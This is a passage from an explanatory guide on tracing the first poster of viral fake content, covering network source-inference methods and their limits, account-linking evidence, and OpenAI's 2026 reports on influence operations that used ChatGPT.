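On a line, the source has two branches, and each new sharer joins the left or the right with equal probability. After *n* shares, the two branches typically differ by about √*n* accounts. The source could therefore be almost anywhere in a middle stretch whose length grows with √*n*, so the chance of picking the right account falls towards zero as the video spreads.

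On a tree where everyone has three contacts, the source has three branches, each starting with one account waiting to receive the video. When an account receives it, its other two contacts start waiting. A branch that gets ahead early therefore has more accounts waiting and tends to stay ahead, so luck in the first few shares has a lasting effect. In the long run, a branch's share of the total, *x*, has the probability density 2(1 − *x*) and exceeds half with probability 1/4. Only one branch can exceed half at a time, so the guess fails with probability 3 × 1/4 and is right with probability 1/4.

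More contacts help only slightly. *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (Shah and Zaman, 2011) calculates the limit for every *d*. It is about 27% with four contacts each and approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, as the number of contacts grows. The limit stays low because once a second account has the video, that account and the source each have *d* − 1 other contacts who lack it. The later spread would have been equally likely if the two had swapped places, so no method can be right more than half the time. Other accounts that receive the video directly from the source can also end up with more than half of the sharers behind them, which lowers the limit further, to about 31%.

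These are limits for very large spreads. Dong, Zhang and Tan (2013), in *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects*, derived exact results for smaller ones. On a line, the chance of a correct guess is C(*n* − 1, ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋) / 2^(*n* − 1). With three contacts each, it is 1/4 + 3 / (4(2⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1)). Their formulas give these values:

| Accounts that have shared | Line | Three contacts each |
|---|---|---|
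| 5 | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 31.8% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 25.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 25.1% |

Observing the spread early helps in both cases, but on the tree most of the benefit is gone once 100 people have shared the video.

A wrong guess can still be useful, because it usually identifies someone who received the video early, and that person may remember who sent it or still have the message. When each account has three contacts, Shah and Zaman's formula simplifies to a probability of *k* / 2^(*k* + 1) that the method picks the *k*th account to share the video. The method picks the source 25% of the time and the second sharer just as often, but it picks one of the first five sharers 89% of the time.

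The chance of finding the source is much higher on some networks. Shah and Zaman prove that it approaches 100% on certain trees that expand slowly, just as the number of junctions within reach grows slowly on a street map. The source must have at least three branches of similar enough size, so that random differences between them average out. Friendship networks usually expand much faster, since a few steps can reach a large part of the population.

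### Uneven networks and deleted posts

Rumor centrality can be misleading when accounts have different numbers of contacts. If an account has passed the video to only one person, rumor centrality treats it as a late recipient, even if it has only two contacts. In one of Shah and Zaman's examples, an account with four contacts had four times the rumor centrality of its neighbour, which had two, but was only twice as likely to be the source. They correct for this by multiplying *R*(*v*) by the probability of one typical order, in which the video reaches nearer accounts before more distant ones.

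Larger imbalances can move the estimate to the wrong community. Khim and Loh (2015), in *Confidence Sets for the Source of a Diffusion in Regular Trees*, join two regular trees by a single link and start the spread in the one with fewer contacts per account. For example, the mayor video might begin among villagers with three contacts each and reach a city where everyone has thirty, so that the city soon contains nearly all the sharers. Khim and Loh prove that, as the spread grows, the account on the city's side of the link will almost certainly have a higher rumor centrality than the source, however far away the source is. They suggest estimating the source separately on each side of the link and investigating both candidates, which works only if the investigator knows where the two communities meet.

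Deleted posts cause another problem, because the source may no longer be among the visible sharers. Zhu and Ying (2012), in *Information Source Detection in the SIR Model*, treat deletion as recovery from an infection. In their model, an account that has deleted the video looks the same as one that never had it, so every account in the network is a possible source. They estimate the source with the Jordan centre, which is the account whose greatest distance to any visible sharer is smallest. A simple procedure finds it:

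1. Every visible sharer sends its name to all its contacts.
2. At each step, every account passes on the names it has just received.
3. The first account to collect all the names is the Jordan centre. If several finish together, the one with the smallest total distance to the sharers wins.

The Jordan centre can differ from the account with the highest rumor centrality. Suppose three more people received the video, and each knows only B in the line of five. C is still the Jordan centre, because nobody is more than two steps away from C. But B now has the highest rumor centrality, because five of the eight sharers, including B, are on B's side of C.

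Zhu and Ying prove that on an infinite tree, the Jordan centre is the starting point of the single most likely history of the spread. Another account could still be the more likely source, because many slightly less likely histories might start from it. They also prove that on regular trees where the item spreads easily enough, the Jordan centre is very likely to be within a fixed distance of the source, no matter how many accounts have the item. *A Robust Information Source Estimator with Sparse Observations* (2013) reaches a similar result when the investigator can see only some of the sharers. Using the Jordan centre also requires little knowledge of the spread, whereas most earlier methods required the rates of infection and recovery, according to *On the Universality of Jordan Centers for Estimating Infection Sources* (2014).

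A fixed distance can still leave many suspects. If everyone has 100 contacts and their circles don't overlap, 10,000 people are within two steps of any account.

### Why loops make it harder

If the network is a tree, an investigator who assumes a source knows which account passed the item to which. Friendship networks have loops, so a person who knows three sharers could have received the item from any of them. Sattarov and Choi (2025), in *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks*, note that most analyses handle this by treating the network as a tree. Shah and Zaman, for instance, assume that the item took the shortest route from each supposed source, and calculate rumor centrality on the tree formed by those routes. This is a reasonable guess, but the proofs for regular trees no longer apply.

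Loops in the network can also make it impossible to tell which of several accounts posted first. *Finding Patient Zero* (Shah, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2020) starts with a source that has infected three contacts, each of whom has infected others. It then removes the source and connects the three contacts in a triangle. Any of the three could now have started the same pattern of infections. If the branches behind them are alike, no method can do better than choosing one of the three at random, which is right a third of the time.

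They use this argument to estimate a ceiling for networks in which any two accounts have the same probability *p* of being in contact:

accuracy < 1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − *p*)^*m*, with *m* = *c*(*c* − 1)/2.

Here *c* is the number of sharers multiplied by *p*, which is roughly how many sharers the source knows, and *m* is the number of pairs among those *c* sharers. The term (1 − *p*)^*m* is the chance that no two of them know each other, in which case the source isn't part of a triangle. With *p* at 0.1, the ceiling on accuracy is 93% for 20 sharers, 57% for 50 and 34% for 100. Actual accuracy may be much lower because the formula leaves out every other kind of confusion. Real friendship networks also have more triangles than random ones, since two friends of the same person often know each other.

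Shah and colleagues also estimate when the trail goes cold. In its early stages, an infection grows exponentially at the rate γ(*R*₀ − 1), where γ is the rate at which people stop passing it on and *R*₀ is the average number of people each early case infects. It therefore reaches most of a network of *N* accounts after about

*t* = ln *N* / (γ(*R*₀ − 1)).

After that, nearly everyone has been infected, and the pattern of infections is of very little use for finding where it began. If people forward a video for a day on average and pass it to three others, the formula gives about seven days for a million accounts and just over ten for a billion. This is only a rough guide for online content, which rarely reaches everyone.

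### Shortening the list of suspects

Other evidence can rule out most of the network before the calculation starts. Suppose only two of the people who forwarded the mayor video belonged to the closed group where it first appeared. If they are direct contacts on a tree where everyone has three contacts, the method picks the wrong person only when that person's branch contains more than half of the sharers. As before, the chance of this is 1/4 for a large spread, so the method is right 75% of the time. Dong and colleagues show that this rises to about 89% if the two suspects are two steps apart, because their positions in the network differ more.

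A longer list of suspects still helps, but less. For *k* suspects who form one connected group on the same tree, the chance of a correct answer is (*k* + 1) / (2*k*) once the spread is large. That is 55% for ten suspects, and it never falls below 50% for any number of suspects. The chance stays this high because many suspects are at the edge of the group, where most of their contacts are not on the list and so cannot be mistaken for the source. If the network is a line, the method eventually does little better than choosing a suspect at random.

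These figures assume that the source is on the list of suspects. If it is not, the calculation will still favour an innocent suspect, as closed-set attribution selects one of the candidate models even when none of them generated the content.

### Arrival times from a few observers

A few reliable arrival times can be more useful than a complete list of sharers. The reporter might find some people who still have the chat and can check when the video arrived and who sent it. If everyone could do this, the reporter could follow the chain back to its start. *Locating the Source of Diffusion in Large-Scale Networks* (Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli, 2012) shows how to estimate the source when only some accounts, called observers, can provide this information.

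Return to the line of five, and suppose that people take an hour on average to forward the video. A received it at 15:00 and E at 17:00. Nobody knows when the spread began, so the method uses the difference between the two arrival times:

| Supposed source | Steps to A | Steps to E | Expected time at E minus time at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | +4 hours |
| B | 1 | 3 | +2 hours |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
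| D | 3 | 1 | −2 hours |
| E | 4 | 0 | −4 hours |

The observed difference is two hours, so B is the best guess. Without the times, it would have been C.

With more observers, the method compares all the arrival times with that of one chosen observer. Let **d** be the list of observed differences and **m**(*s*) the list expected if *s* is the source. If delays vary around their average in a bell curve, the best choice on a tree is the *s* with the smallest value of

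(**d** − **m**(*s*))ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (**d** − **m**(*s*)).

The matrix Λ describes how much the differences vary by chance and how much they vary together. Its inverse gives less weight to observers at the end of long chains, where random delays add up. It also prevents the same delay from being counted twice when the item reached two observers by routes that partly overlap. Pinto and colleagues prove that no other method is right more often under these conditions. For networks with loops, they assume the item spread along the shortest routes, and the guarantee no longer holds.

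The number of observers needed depends heavily on how they are chosen. Pinto and colleagues simulated networks of 100 accounts with fairly steady delays. To find the source 90% of the time, they had to observe between 4% and 34% of the accounts when they chose those with the most contacts, and between 25% and 49% when they chose at random.

Arrival times can be useless if the accounts that record them are badly placed. Zhan and colleagues give the example of three accounts in a line, where only the middle one records when the item arrived. If every step takes exactly one hour, the item arrives after an hour from either end, so the time can't show which end it came from. Knowing the sender would show this, which is why Pinto and colleagues' observers record the sender as well as the time.

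### Using several spreads and naming several accounts

An account that spreads one fake often spreads others. If the same source starts several items that spread independently, random delays tend to average out. Pinto and colleagues prove that when the network is a tree, the chance of finding the source approaches its maximum at least exponentially fast as the number of items grows. This maximum is the success rate the method would have if delays never varied, and it can be below 100% because two accounts may be equally far from every observer.

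Combining several items from the same first poster also helps when posting times are unknown. If the method can identify the right one of two suspects 75% of the time, taking the majority answer from five independent items would be right about 90% of the time. Five snapshots of one video don't provide the same benefit, because they all reflect the same chance events early in its spread. In a coordinated campaign, several accounts may take turns posting first, and combining their items would then attribute them all to one account with unjustified confidence.

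When the evidence can't single out one account, the investigator can name a group that probably includes the source. Khim and Loh prove that on regular trees with at least three contacts per account, the group size needed to include the source with a probability of, say, 95% doesn't grow with the number of sharers. A group large enough for ten thousand sharers would also be large enough for ten million. One way to choose the group is to take every account within a certain distance of the one with the highest rumor centrality.

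On a line, the group has no such fixed size, because the stretch that could contain the source keeps growing. By the coin-toss argument, a 95% group would need about 20 accounts out of 100 and about 200 out of 10,000. Khim and Loh's proof also leaves some constants unspecified, so it doesn't give an exact number of suspects for a real case. A short list is still more useful to an investigation than a single name that is probably wrong, because the reporter can ask everyone on it where they got the video.

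### A protocol that hides the source

All these methods work because ordinary sharing spreads outward from the source in every direction, which tends to leave the source near the middle. In *Spy vs. Spy*, Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues (2014) designed a way of spreading messages that removes this clue. The goal was to protect anonymous posters, especially under authoritarian governments, where their safety may depend on staying unknown. In one example, a message announces the time and place of a protest. An official who observes the attendees learns who received the message, and could use network source inference to look for its author.

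Their protocol, adaptive diffusion, moves the centre of the spread away from the author. It works like this on a tree where everyone has three contacts:

1. The author sends the message to one randomly chosen contact, who becomes the "virtual source".
2. The virtual source sends it to their two other contacts. The four people who now have the message form a balanced tree with the virtual source in the middle and the author at the edge.
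3. The app decides at random whether the virtual source keeps the role or passes it to a contact further from the author. At this point, the probability of keeping it is 1/3.
4. The message spreads until the recipients again form a balanced tree around whoever has the role, and the app repeats the random choice.

After the second round, ten people have the message. Three are one step from the centre and six are two steps away. The author is one of the three with probability 1/3 and one of the six with probability 2/3, so everyone except the person at the centre has the same 1/9 chance of being the author. The app adjusts the probability of keeping the role in later rounds so that these chances stay equal.

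| Recipients | Best guess right, ordinary spreading | Best guess right, adaptive diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 11% |
| 3,070 | 25% | 0.03% |

Both columns assume the same network, the same number of recipients and the best possible estimation method for each case, so the difference between them comes entirely from how the message spreads. Such a snapshot doesn't contain the information needed to identify the author, and a better estimation method wouldn't change that.

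Adaptive diffusion hides the author but takes up to twice as long to reach a given number of people as passing the message on immediately. The proof assumes a regular tree and recipients who always forward the message, although Fanti and colleagues found that the protocol hid the source nearly as well as possible on a sample of Facebook's real network.

Hiding the author is harder when the investigator has observers inside the network. *Hiding the Rumor Source* (Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues, 2015) considers "spies" who report when a message arrived and who relayed it. The instructions that coordinate the spread can reveal the author to these spies, so the paper uses a different version of the protocol that sends fewer instructions.

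Adaptive diffusion also has to run on an app that doesn't store authorship centrally. The anonymous apps of the time, such as Whisper and Yik Yak, kept authors' details on their own servers, where a government could demand them. TikTok and Facebook also keep these details on their servers, so even a perfectly disguised spread would not hide the first poster from a platform that still has its upload logs.

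## How network source inference performs in tests and on real platforms

The guarantees behind rumor centrality and the Jordan centre hold only for simplified networks. Most newer methods instead train a neural network on thousands of simulated spreads from known accounts, so that it learns which patterns of sharers usually go with which source. These methods beat the older formulas in tests, but most of the tests use simulated spreads on small networks and give the software far more information than a reporter would have.

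### Learned detectors on simulated spreads

A graph neural network suits this task because it uses the connections between accounts as well as data about each account. It starts with a few numbers for each account that indicate whether the account has the item, has stopped passing it on or never received it. In each round, it updates every account's numbers using those of the account's contacts. After five rounds, an account's numbers reflect the states of accounts up to five connections away, and the model converts them into a probability that the spread began with that account.

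In *Graph Neural Networks for Source Detection*, Sterchi, Brack and Hilfiker (2026) compared four graph neural networks with older methods on six real contact networks, including a karate club, a group of dolphins and a high school. For each member, they simulated 500 spreads to train the detectors and 100 more to test them. They gave the software every member's state, how long each spread had lasted and how easily the item passed between contacts. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of spreads in which the true source was among a method's five highest-ranked members.

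| Network | Members | Random sharers | Jordan centre | Best graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate | 34 | 39.4% | 52.7% | 72.9% |
| Fraternity | 58 | 42.1% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| Dolphins | 62 | 33.1% | 41.6% | 60.3% |
| Iceland | 75 | 26.5% | 35.8% | 58.0% |
| Workplace | 92 | 38.1% | 45.2% | 55.6% |
| High school | 327 | 38.2% | 45.8% | 48.1% |

The design from *Finding Patient Zero* was the best of the four on every network. But five guesses is a lot for a group this small. On average, about 14 of the 34 karate club members had the item, so five guesses covered more than a third of them. On the high school network, it was only two points better than the Jordan centre, which needs no training. Some of the advantage also comes from the simulated examples. An ordinary neural network with no information about who knew whom reached 67.9% on the karate network.

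Sterchi and colleagues ran a smaller test on a network of 4,941 members, where nearly 2,000 had the item on average. The source was among the graph neural network's top five guesses 25.0% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. Five random names out of 2,000 would include the source only 0.25% of the time, so most of that 15.1% must come from spreads that died out early and left few suspects. The model's best guess was about six steps from the true source on average, half as far as a random guess. An investigator would need a list of 507 members on average to be 90% sure of including the source, according to the model's own probabilities.

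The researchers also trained the detectors with poor information about the spread. When the training spreads lasted anywhere from almost no time to four times the true duration, accuracy fell, though hardly at all on some of the denser networks. Uncertainty about the infection rate lowered accuracy modestly. In the hardest version, 95% of the rates used for training lay between about 0.23 and 4.3 times the true one. Those rates were still centered on the true rate, so the result is weak evidence that the detectors can tolerate an estimate that is consistently too high or too low.

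Sterchi and colleagues dispute the claim, made in several earlier papers, that graph neural networks are independent of any spreading model. They point out that all these detectors learn from simulations, and a simulation needs rules for how items spread. A detector trained for the mayor video would therefore depend on the programmer's assumptions about how people forward videos.

The only real case they tested was the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in Mexico. They trained the detector on simulated spreads along airline routes, then gave it the 15 countries that had reported infections after 12 weeks. The detector and two older methods all ranked a small group of countries highest, mainly Costa Rica, El Salvador, Mexico and Cuba. The older methods put almost all their probability on El Salvador, so an investigator who accepted their top answer would have had roughly the right region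 but the wrong country.

### What the times of contact add

A record of when people were in contact can rule out possible sources. If A met B on Monday and B met C on Tuesday, an item could have passed from A to C through B, but not from C to A. In *Finding Patient Zero in Temporal Contact Networks*, Brack, Sterchi and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on eight networks with such records. The networks describe real physical contact, from grooming among 19 baboons to meetings between 2,133 sex workers and clients in Brazil. The spreads were again simulated.

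The Backtracking Network and belief propagation performed best in almost every case. The Backtracking Network is a graph neural network that also receives the contact times. Belief propagation needs no training. It estimates the probabilities of when the item reached each member, then repeatedly revises them to fit the estimates for that member's contacts. Earlier studies of graph neural networks, including the one by Sterchi and colleagues, had not compared these networks with belief propagation, so they may have overstated the advantage of learned detectors.

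The next table gives the top-5 accuracy of the best method on five of the networks, with the accuracy of random choice in brackets. *R*₀ is again the average number of others that each early case infects.

| Network | *R*₀ = 1.5 | *R*₀ = 2.0 | *R*₀ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village in Malawi | 85% (76%) | 68% (50%) | 50% (29%) |
| Office in France | 89% (74%) | 78% (54%) | 65% (40%) |
| Students in Copenhagen | 73% (64%) | 61% (51%) | 48% (42%) |
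| Check-ins in Tokyo | 99% (88%) | 98% (82%) | 98% (76%) |
| Sex workers and clients in Brazil | 99% (83%) | 99% (74%) | 99% (69%) |

In the village, the office and the student group, accuracy fell steeply as the item became easier to pass on, because larger spreads left more suspects. Accuracy barely changed in the Tokyo and Brazilian networks, where contacts were sparse. Few members of a sparse network can reach many others through contacts in the right order, so the contact times alone exclude many suspects.

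Small spreads inflate all these scores. At the lowest transmission level, between 57% and 74% of spreads reached five members or fewer, and any method can find the source of such a spread by naming everyone involved. If 60% of spreads are that small and a method scores 85% overall, it finds the source of only (85 − 60) / 40, or 62.5%, of the larger spreads.

Brack and colleagues then hid some members' states on four of the smaller networks. The two leading methods still performed well overall, although belief propagation deteriorated quickly on the Malawian village network. A method called the soft margin estimator, mediocre with complete information, became competitive when only a small part of the network was visible. It simulates many spreads from each possible source and ranks highest the source whose simulations most resemble the observed spread. This resemblance is easier to judge when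 there are fewer members to match.

The researchers chose the hidden members at random. On a real platform, the person who posted a fake has more reason than most to delete it, so the missing accounts are likely to include the source. The tests of wrong assumptions also changed *R*₀ only slightly, from 2.0 to about 1.9 or 2.1. Even so, a start time that was wrong by up to a tenth of the spread's duration noticeably worsened the performance of both leading methods on the village and office networks. Neither method has a track record on networks of 100,000 members or more, and most large platforms have far more users than that.

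### Results on real reposts

Tests on real social media posts usually don't measure whether a system can identify the first poster. In *Latent Distribution Modeling for Source Localization under Training-Inference Observation Mismatch*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their system, TGLR, on cascades from Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo. Each cascade consists of a post and the reposts and replies that followed it. Like some earlier researchers, they counted the earliest 10% of users in each cascade as its sources, so in a cascade of 500 users the system has to pick out the first 50. This could help a reporter decide whom to interview, but it does not show which of them posted first.

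Researchers can train a detector on complete histories of past spreads, but an investigator often has only one snapshot of a new spread. To address this problem, TGLR learns during training how accounts' features relate to the way a spread develops over time. Given a single snapshot, it adjusts its description of each account to resemble those it learned from full histories.

Hou and colleagues measured success with F1, which combines the share of named accounts that are sources with the share of sources that the method names. If 10% of users were sources, naming every user as a source would score 0.18. TGLR scored 0.31 to 0.38 on the real cascades and 0.41 to 0.60 on simulated ones. The researchers say scores were generally lower on real cascades because real posts don't follow a fixed spreading model and users differ greatly in influence and activity. On Weibo, a graph neural network from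 2019 did slightly better than TGLR.

Deep generative methods such as *PDSL* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) try to describe the uncertainty about the sources instead of giving only one answer. *PDSL* trains one network to propose likely sets of sources and another to predict how the item would spread from them. It then compares the predicted spread with the observed one and revises the proposed sources to reduce the difference. It doesn't require the number of sources in advance, which is useful when several accounts may have posted the item independently.

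PDSL's developers tested it on simulated spreads and on real cascades from Twitter and Douban, a Chinese site for discussing books and films. With the earliest 10% of users counted as the sources, its F1 score was 0.60 on Twitter and 0.58 on Douban. Each score is the average of the F1 for recognising sources and the F1 for recognising everyone else, so it is not comparable with TGLR's. A method that labelled nobody a source would score about 0.47 on this measure.

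Hou and colleagues retested PDSL on their own simulated spreads and found an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, little or no better than guessing. They may have given it less information about how the spread progressed than its developers did, so the retest doesn't prove the original results wrong, but it suggests that performance depends heavily on the set-up.

A reporter may find the chain of sharing more useful than a ranked list of sources. *Deep Identification of Propagation Trees in Graph Diffusion* (Memon, Seshagiri and colleagues, 2025) presents software that tries to infer who passed an item to whom. The software uses two accounts' characteristics to estimate how likely one is to influence the other, and draws the most probable chain. It uses that chain to improve the estimates and repeats the process. If the software correctly identified even one link in the spread of the mayor video,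 the reporter would know whom to question next.

### Where platforms break the assumptions

On TikTok, a list of followers is an unreliable guide to how an item could have spread, because people also find videos through recommendations. Suppose three in ten people who reposted the mayor video found it that way. If the steps were independent, a chain of ten reposts would stay on the follower network throughout only 0.7^10, or about 3%, of the time. The software would either treat the sharers as unconnected groups or fill the gaps between them with people who had nothing to do with the video.

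Simultaneous posting can make an innocent person look like the source. In the earlier line of five people, suppose A and E each uploaded the video from a Telegram group and it spread inwards until everyone had it. Rumor centrality and the Jordan centre would both select C, who was the last to receive it. A method that allows for several sources could avoid this mistake, but it would still need enough evidence to tell two uploads from one. In a coordinated campaign, dozens of accounts may post within minutes of each other, and the order in which they post may reveal little about who organised the campaign.

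Missing reposts further distort the record of how content spread, because deletions and private accounts affect some communities more than others. Even the visible reposts may not show the route. X links a repost to the original post, even when the user found it through somebody else's repost. This makes it easy to find the first post in that cascade but hard to reconstruct how the content passed from one user to the next.

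The repost button therefore removes much of the need for inference. If the stranger on Facebook had used it to share an earlier Facebook post, the reporter could have followed the link back. Tracing becomes difficult when people save the video and upload it as a new file, which breaks the link. Followers are then a particularly poor guide to where the uploader found the video, because the file may have come from another platform.

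The companies with the best data for source inference need it least, because they can sort uploads by time. Source inference is more useful where even the company can't search the content, such as on encrypted messaging apps. But investigators there have to reconstruct the network from interviews and seized phones.

### Measuring influence between communities

When investigators can't map the connections between accounts, they can use a Hawkes process to compare the times of posts in whole communities. A Hawkes process is a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Here, the events are posts of the same item, so a post on TikTok may raise the chance of one on X. The method requires the time and community of each post, but no follower lists.

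The expected rate of new posts on X at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + the sum, over all earlier posts, of *w* × β × e^(−β(*t* − *s*)).

Here μ is the background rate, which covers posts not triggered by any earlier post in the data. For each earlier post, *s* is the time it appeared and *w* is the average number of posts on X that a post from its community directly causes. β determines how quickly an earlier post's influence fades. Researchers estimate μ, *w* and β by fitting the model to a large collection of past posts.

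Suppose the mayor video appeared on Telegram at 13:00, TikTok at 14:00 and X at 15:00. Let μ be 0.1 posts an hour and β be 1 per hour. Past data suggest that a Telegram post causes 0.6 posts on X on average and a TikTok post causes 0.3. Each possible cause of the X post gets a probability in proportion to its contribution to the rate at 15:00:

| Possible cause | Contribution per hour | Probability |
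|---|---|---|
| Telegram post | 0.6 × e^(−2) = 0.081 | 28% |
| TikTok post | 0.3 × e^(−1) = 0.110 | 38% |
| Something outside the data | 0.100 | 34% |

The TikTok post may itself have come from Telegram. If the same kind of calculation puts the chance of that at 50%, the probability that the X post came from Telegram, either directly or through TikTok, is 28% plus half of 38%, or 47%. Summing these probabilities over thousands of items gives an estimate of how much each community influences the others.

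Zannettou and colleagues used this approach in two studies. *The Web Centipede* (2017) followed links to mainstream and alternative news sites across Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. It found that alt-right communities on Reddit and 4chan could have a surprising amount of influence on what appeared on Twitter. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) used perceptual hashes to group copies of memes from those platforms and Gab, a smaller social network. It found that 4chan's politics board, /pol/, had a large influence because it produced so many memes, while the Reddit forum The_Donald was the most efficient at getting its memes posted elsewhere.

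These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because Reddit closed The_Donald in 2020 and recommendation feeds have since had more influence on what people see. The method is still useful for questions such as whether a particular forum regularly supplies fakes to larger platforms. It gives much weaker evidence about a single video, because the values of *w* describe average behaviour and the method identifies a community rather than an account.

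Communities missing from the data can also make one platform appear to influence another when it doesn't. For example, members of a closed group may habitually post videos on TikTok first and on X an hour later. If the data leave out the group, the model may treat the TikTok posts as the cause of the X posts because they regularly come first. A high background rate can be a sign that something is missing, but it can't identify the missing community.

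### Locating a source on another network

An item that investigators see spreading on one network may have started on another. *Source Localization for Cross Network Information Diffusion* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a malicious project on GitHub, where programmers publish code. More than 40 discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, linked to it. The paper's method, CNSL, uses the affected discussions to estimate which GitHub projects the spread began with.

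CNSL uses separate models for the two networks because items may spread differently on each. It first estimates the probability that an item from a proposed set of sources would reach each GitHub project. It then uses the links between the sites to transfer those probabilities to Stack Overflow, where the second model estimates which discussions the item would reach. Finally, it looks for the sources that best explain which discussions were actually affected. It also considers features such as a project's text description.

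Ling and colleagues collected real data on misinformation passing from GitHub to Stack Overflow and also simulated spread between physical and social networks. They report that their method, CNSL, performed substantially better than methods designed for a single network. But CNSL is given the structure of both networks and every link between them, and it assumes that items travel in only one direction. The GitHub example suits these conditions unusually well, because a web address in a Stack Overflow discussion shows exactly which GitHub project is being discussed.

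The mayor video has no such link. The group member who uploaded it to TikTok may have used a different name there, and nothing in either network shows that the two accounts belong to the same person. An investigator would have to connect the accounts by other means before CNSL could trace the video from TikTok back to the group.

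## Identifying the people behind the accounts

The person who uploaded the mayor video to TikTok may also run some of the accounts that post links to the three fake newspaper sites. To find out, an investigator first looks for evidence that the same person or group runs the accounts, then tries to connect at least one account to a named person or organisation. Linking the accounts helps because a mistake on any one of them can reveal who runs them all. But a wrong link can put an uninvolved person under suspicion for the whole campaign.

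### Evidence that links accounts

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting times and shared text | Anyone, if the posts are public | Accounts act together | Big news makes strangers post the same thing at once |
| Sign-up email, phone number and device | The platform or AI provider | Accounts share an owner | People rent phone numbers and use disposable addresses |
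| Payments | Banks, payment companies, platforms, AI providers | A named payer | The card may be stolen, or someone else may have paid |
| Network addresses | Platforms, AI providers, internet companies | A location or subscriber | VPNs hide the user's own address, and households share one |
| Domains and hosting | Registrars and hosting companies, with some public records | Websites share an owner | Unrelated sites often share a server |
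| Language | Anyone with the text | The writer's first language | Software can translate, and people can imitate |
| Working hours | Anyone with enough timestamps | A time zone | Software can schedule posts |
| Leaked data | Whoever has a copy | Reused usernames, emails and passwords | Leaks may be old or forged |
| Prompts and uploaded documents | The AI provider | Aims, colleagues and clients | Operators exaggerate to their bosses |

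Outsiders usually start with timing because it requires only public posts. Suppose two unrelated accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. On average they will post within a minute of each other 10 × 10 × 120 / 86,400 times a day, or about four times a month, so a few coincidences mean nothing. If one in a thousand of these coincidences involves the same link, the expected number of matches per pair of accounts, λ, is about 0.0042 a month. The chance of at least *k* matches is then roughly λ^*k* / *k*!. A group of 500 accounts contains 124,750 pairs, which gives these totals:

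| Matches required in a month | Unrelated pairs that would qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 520 |
| 2 | About 1 |
| 3 | About 0.002 |

Three matches would therefore be strong evidence only if the accounts choose their links and times independently. But when a famous person dies, thousands of strangers share the same article within minutes. Repeated matches on obscure links, or on comments with the same typing error, are harder to explain innocently.

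Registrars have hidden most domain owners' names from the public since European privacy rules took effect in 2018, so investigators rely on registration dates, old copies of ownership records and the ID numbers that sites use for advertising or visitor statistics. If the three fake newspapers had the same advertising ID, one person or company would probably be collecting the money from all of them. A shared server would be much weaker evidence of a connection, because a hosting company may put thousands of customers on one machine.

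Language and working hours can narrow the search but rarely identify a country. Moscow, Istanbul and Nairobi share a time zone, so an account that goes quiet every night from midnight to seven Moscow time could be run from any of them. An operator's prompts are often more revealing, because the AI provider can see who asked for a fluent English comment, in which language and with what instructions, while the public sees only the comment.

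### Five operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026

OpenAI regularly bans groups of ChatGPT accounts that it links to covert influence campaigns and publishes some of the evidence. Its reports from June, August and October 2026 cover five such groups.

| Operation | What started the inquiry | What tied the accounts together | Who OpenAI thinks was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" (June) | Not disclosed | Prompts, work reports and ChatGPT output found on X | People in China, probably at a private company it does not name |
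| "Tech and Tariffs" (June) | Not disclosed | Vocabulary in prompts, ChatGPT output and interactions on X | People in China, affiliation unknown |
| Burke Institute (August) | AI-generated social media posts | Promotion of one institute and work on related Telegram channels | People in Russia, no organisation named |
| "Dark Clark" (October) | Not given in news coverage | Internal reports about one front organisation | People in Russia, possibly connected to a group called Politology |
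| "Bogus Bylines" (October) | Not given in news coverage | Articles and pitches under seven false names | People in Iran, possibly working for hire |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the two Chinese groups. Both wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese, and both used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from China. The Data Center Bandwagon operators asked ChatGPT for English comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and accounts posing as Americans then posted them on X. OpenAI found its model's output in those posts and could therefore connect ChatGPT accounts to X accounts, which neither the public nor X could easily have done alone.

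The operators also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One report covered how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and avoid looking coordinated. From this material, OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. This attribution is unusually specific, but outsiders cannot test it without the company's name.

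For Tech and Tariffs, OpenAI had weaker evidence of who employed the operators. They used language typical of China's public security system to request risk assessments of protests and police incidents, and one called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. A police officer or a contractor who sells to the police might write this way. OpenAI could not establish which organisation the operators belonged to.

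OpenAI also linked Tech and Tariffs to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI based the link on their public behaviour. They repeatedly reposted and interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted the post were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them independently, which supports the view that they were inauthentic but does not show who ran them. Independent confirmation would be especially valuable because OpenAI was the target of the false claims and has a financial interest in the data centre debate.

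The same report describes an account that posted a cartoon from Tech and Tariffs and had shared images of the Philippine president that also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation. Anyone can copy an image, and OpenAI said the overlap could not conclusively connect the two.

### The Burke Institute

The August investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation. Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community in Israel and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concludes that the ChatGPT accounts behind the posts very likely originated in Russia.

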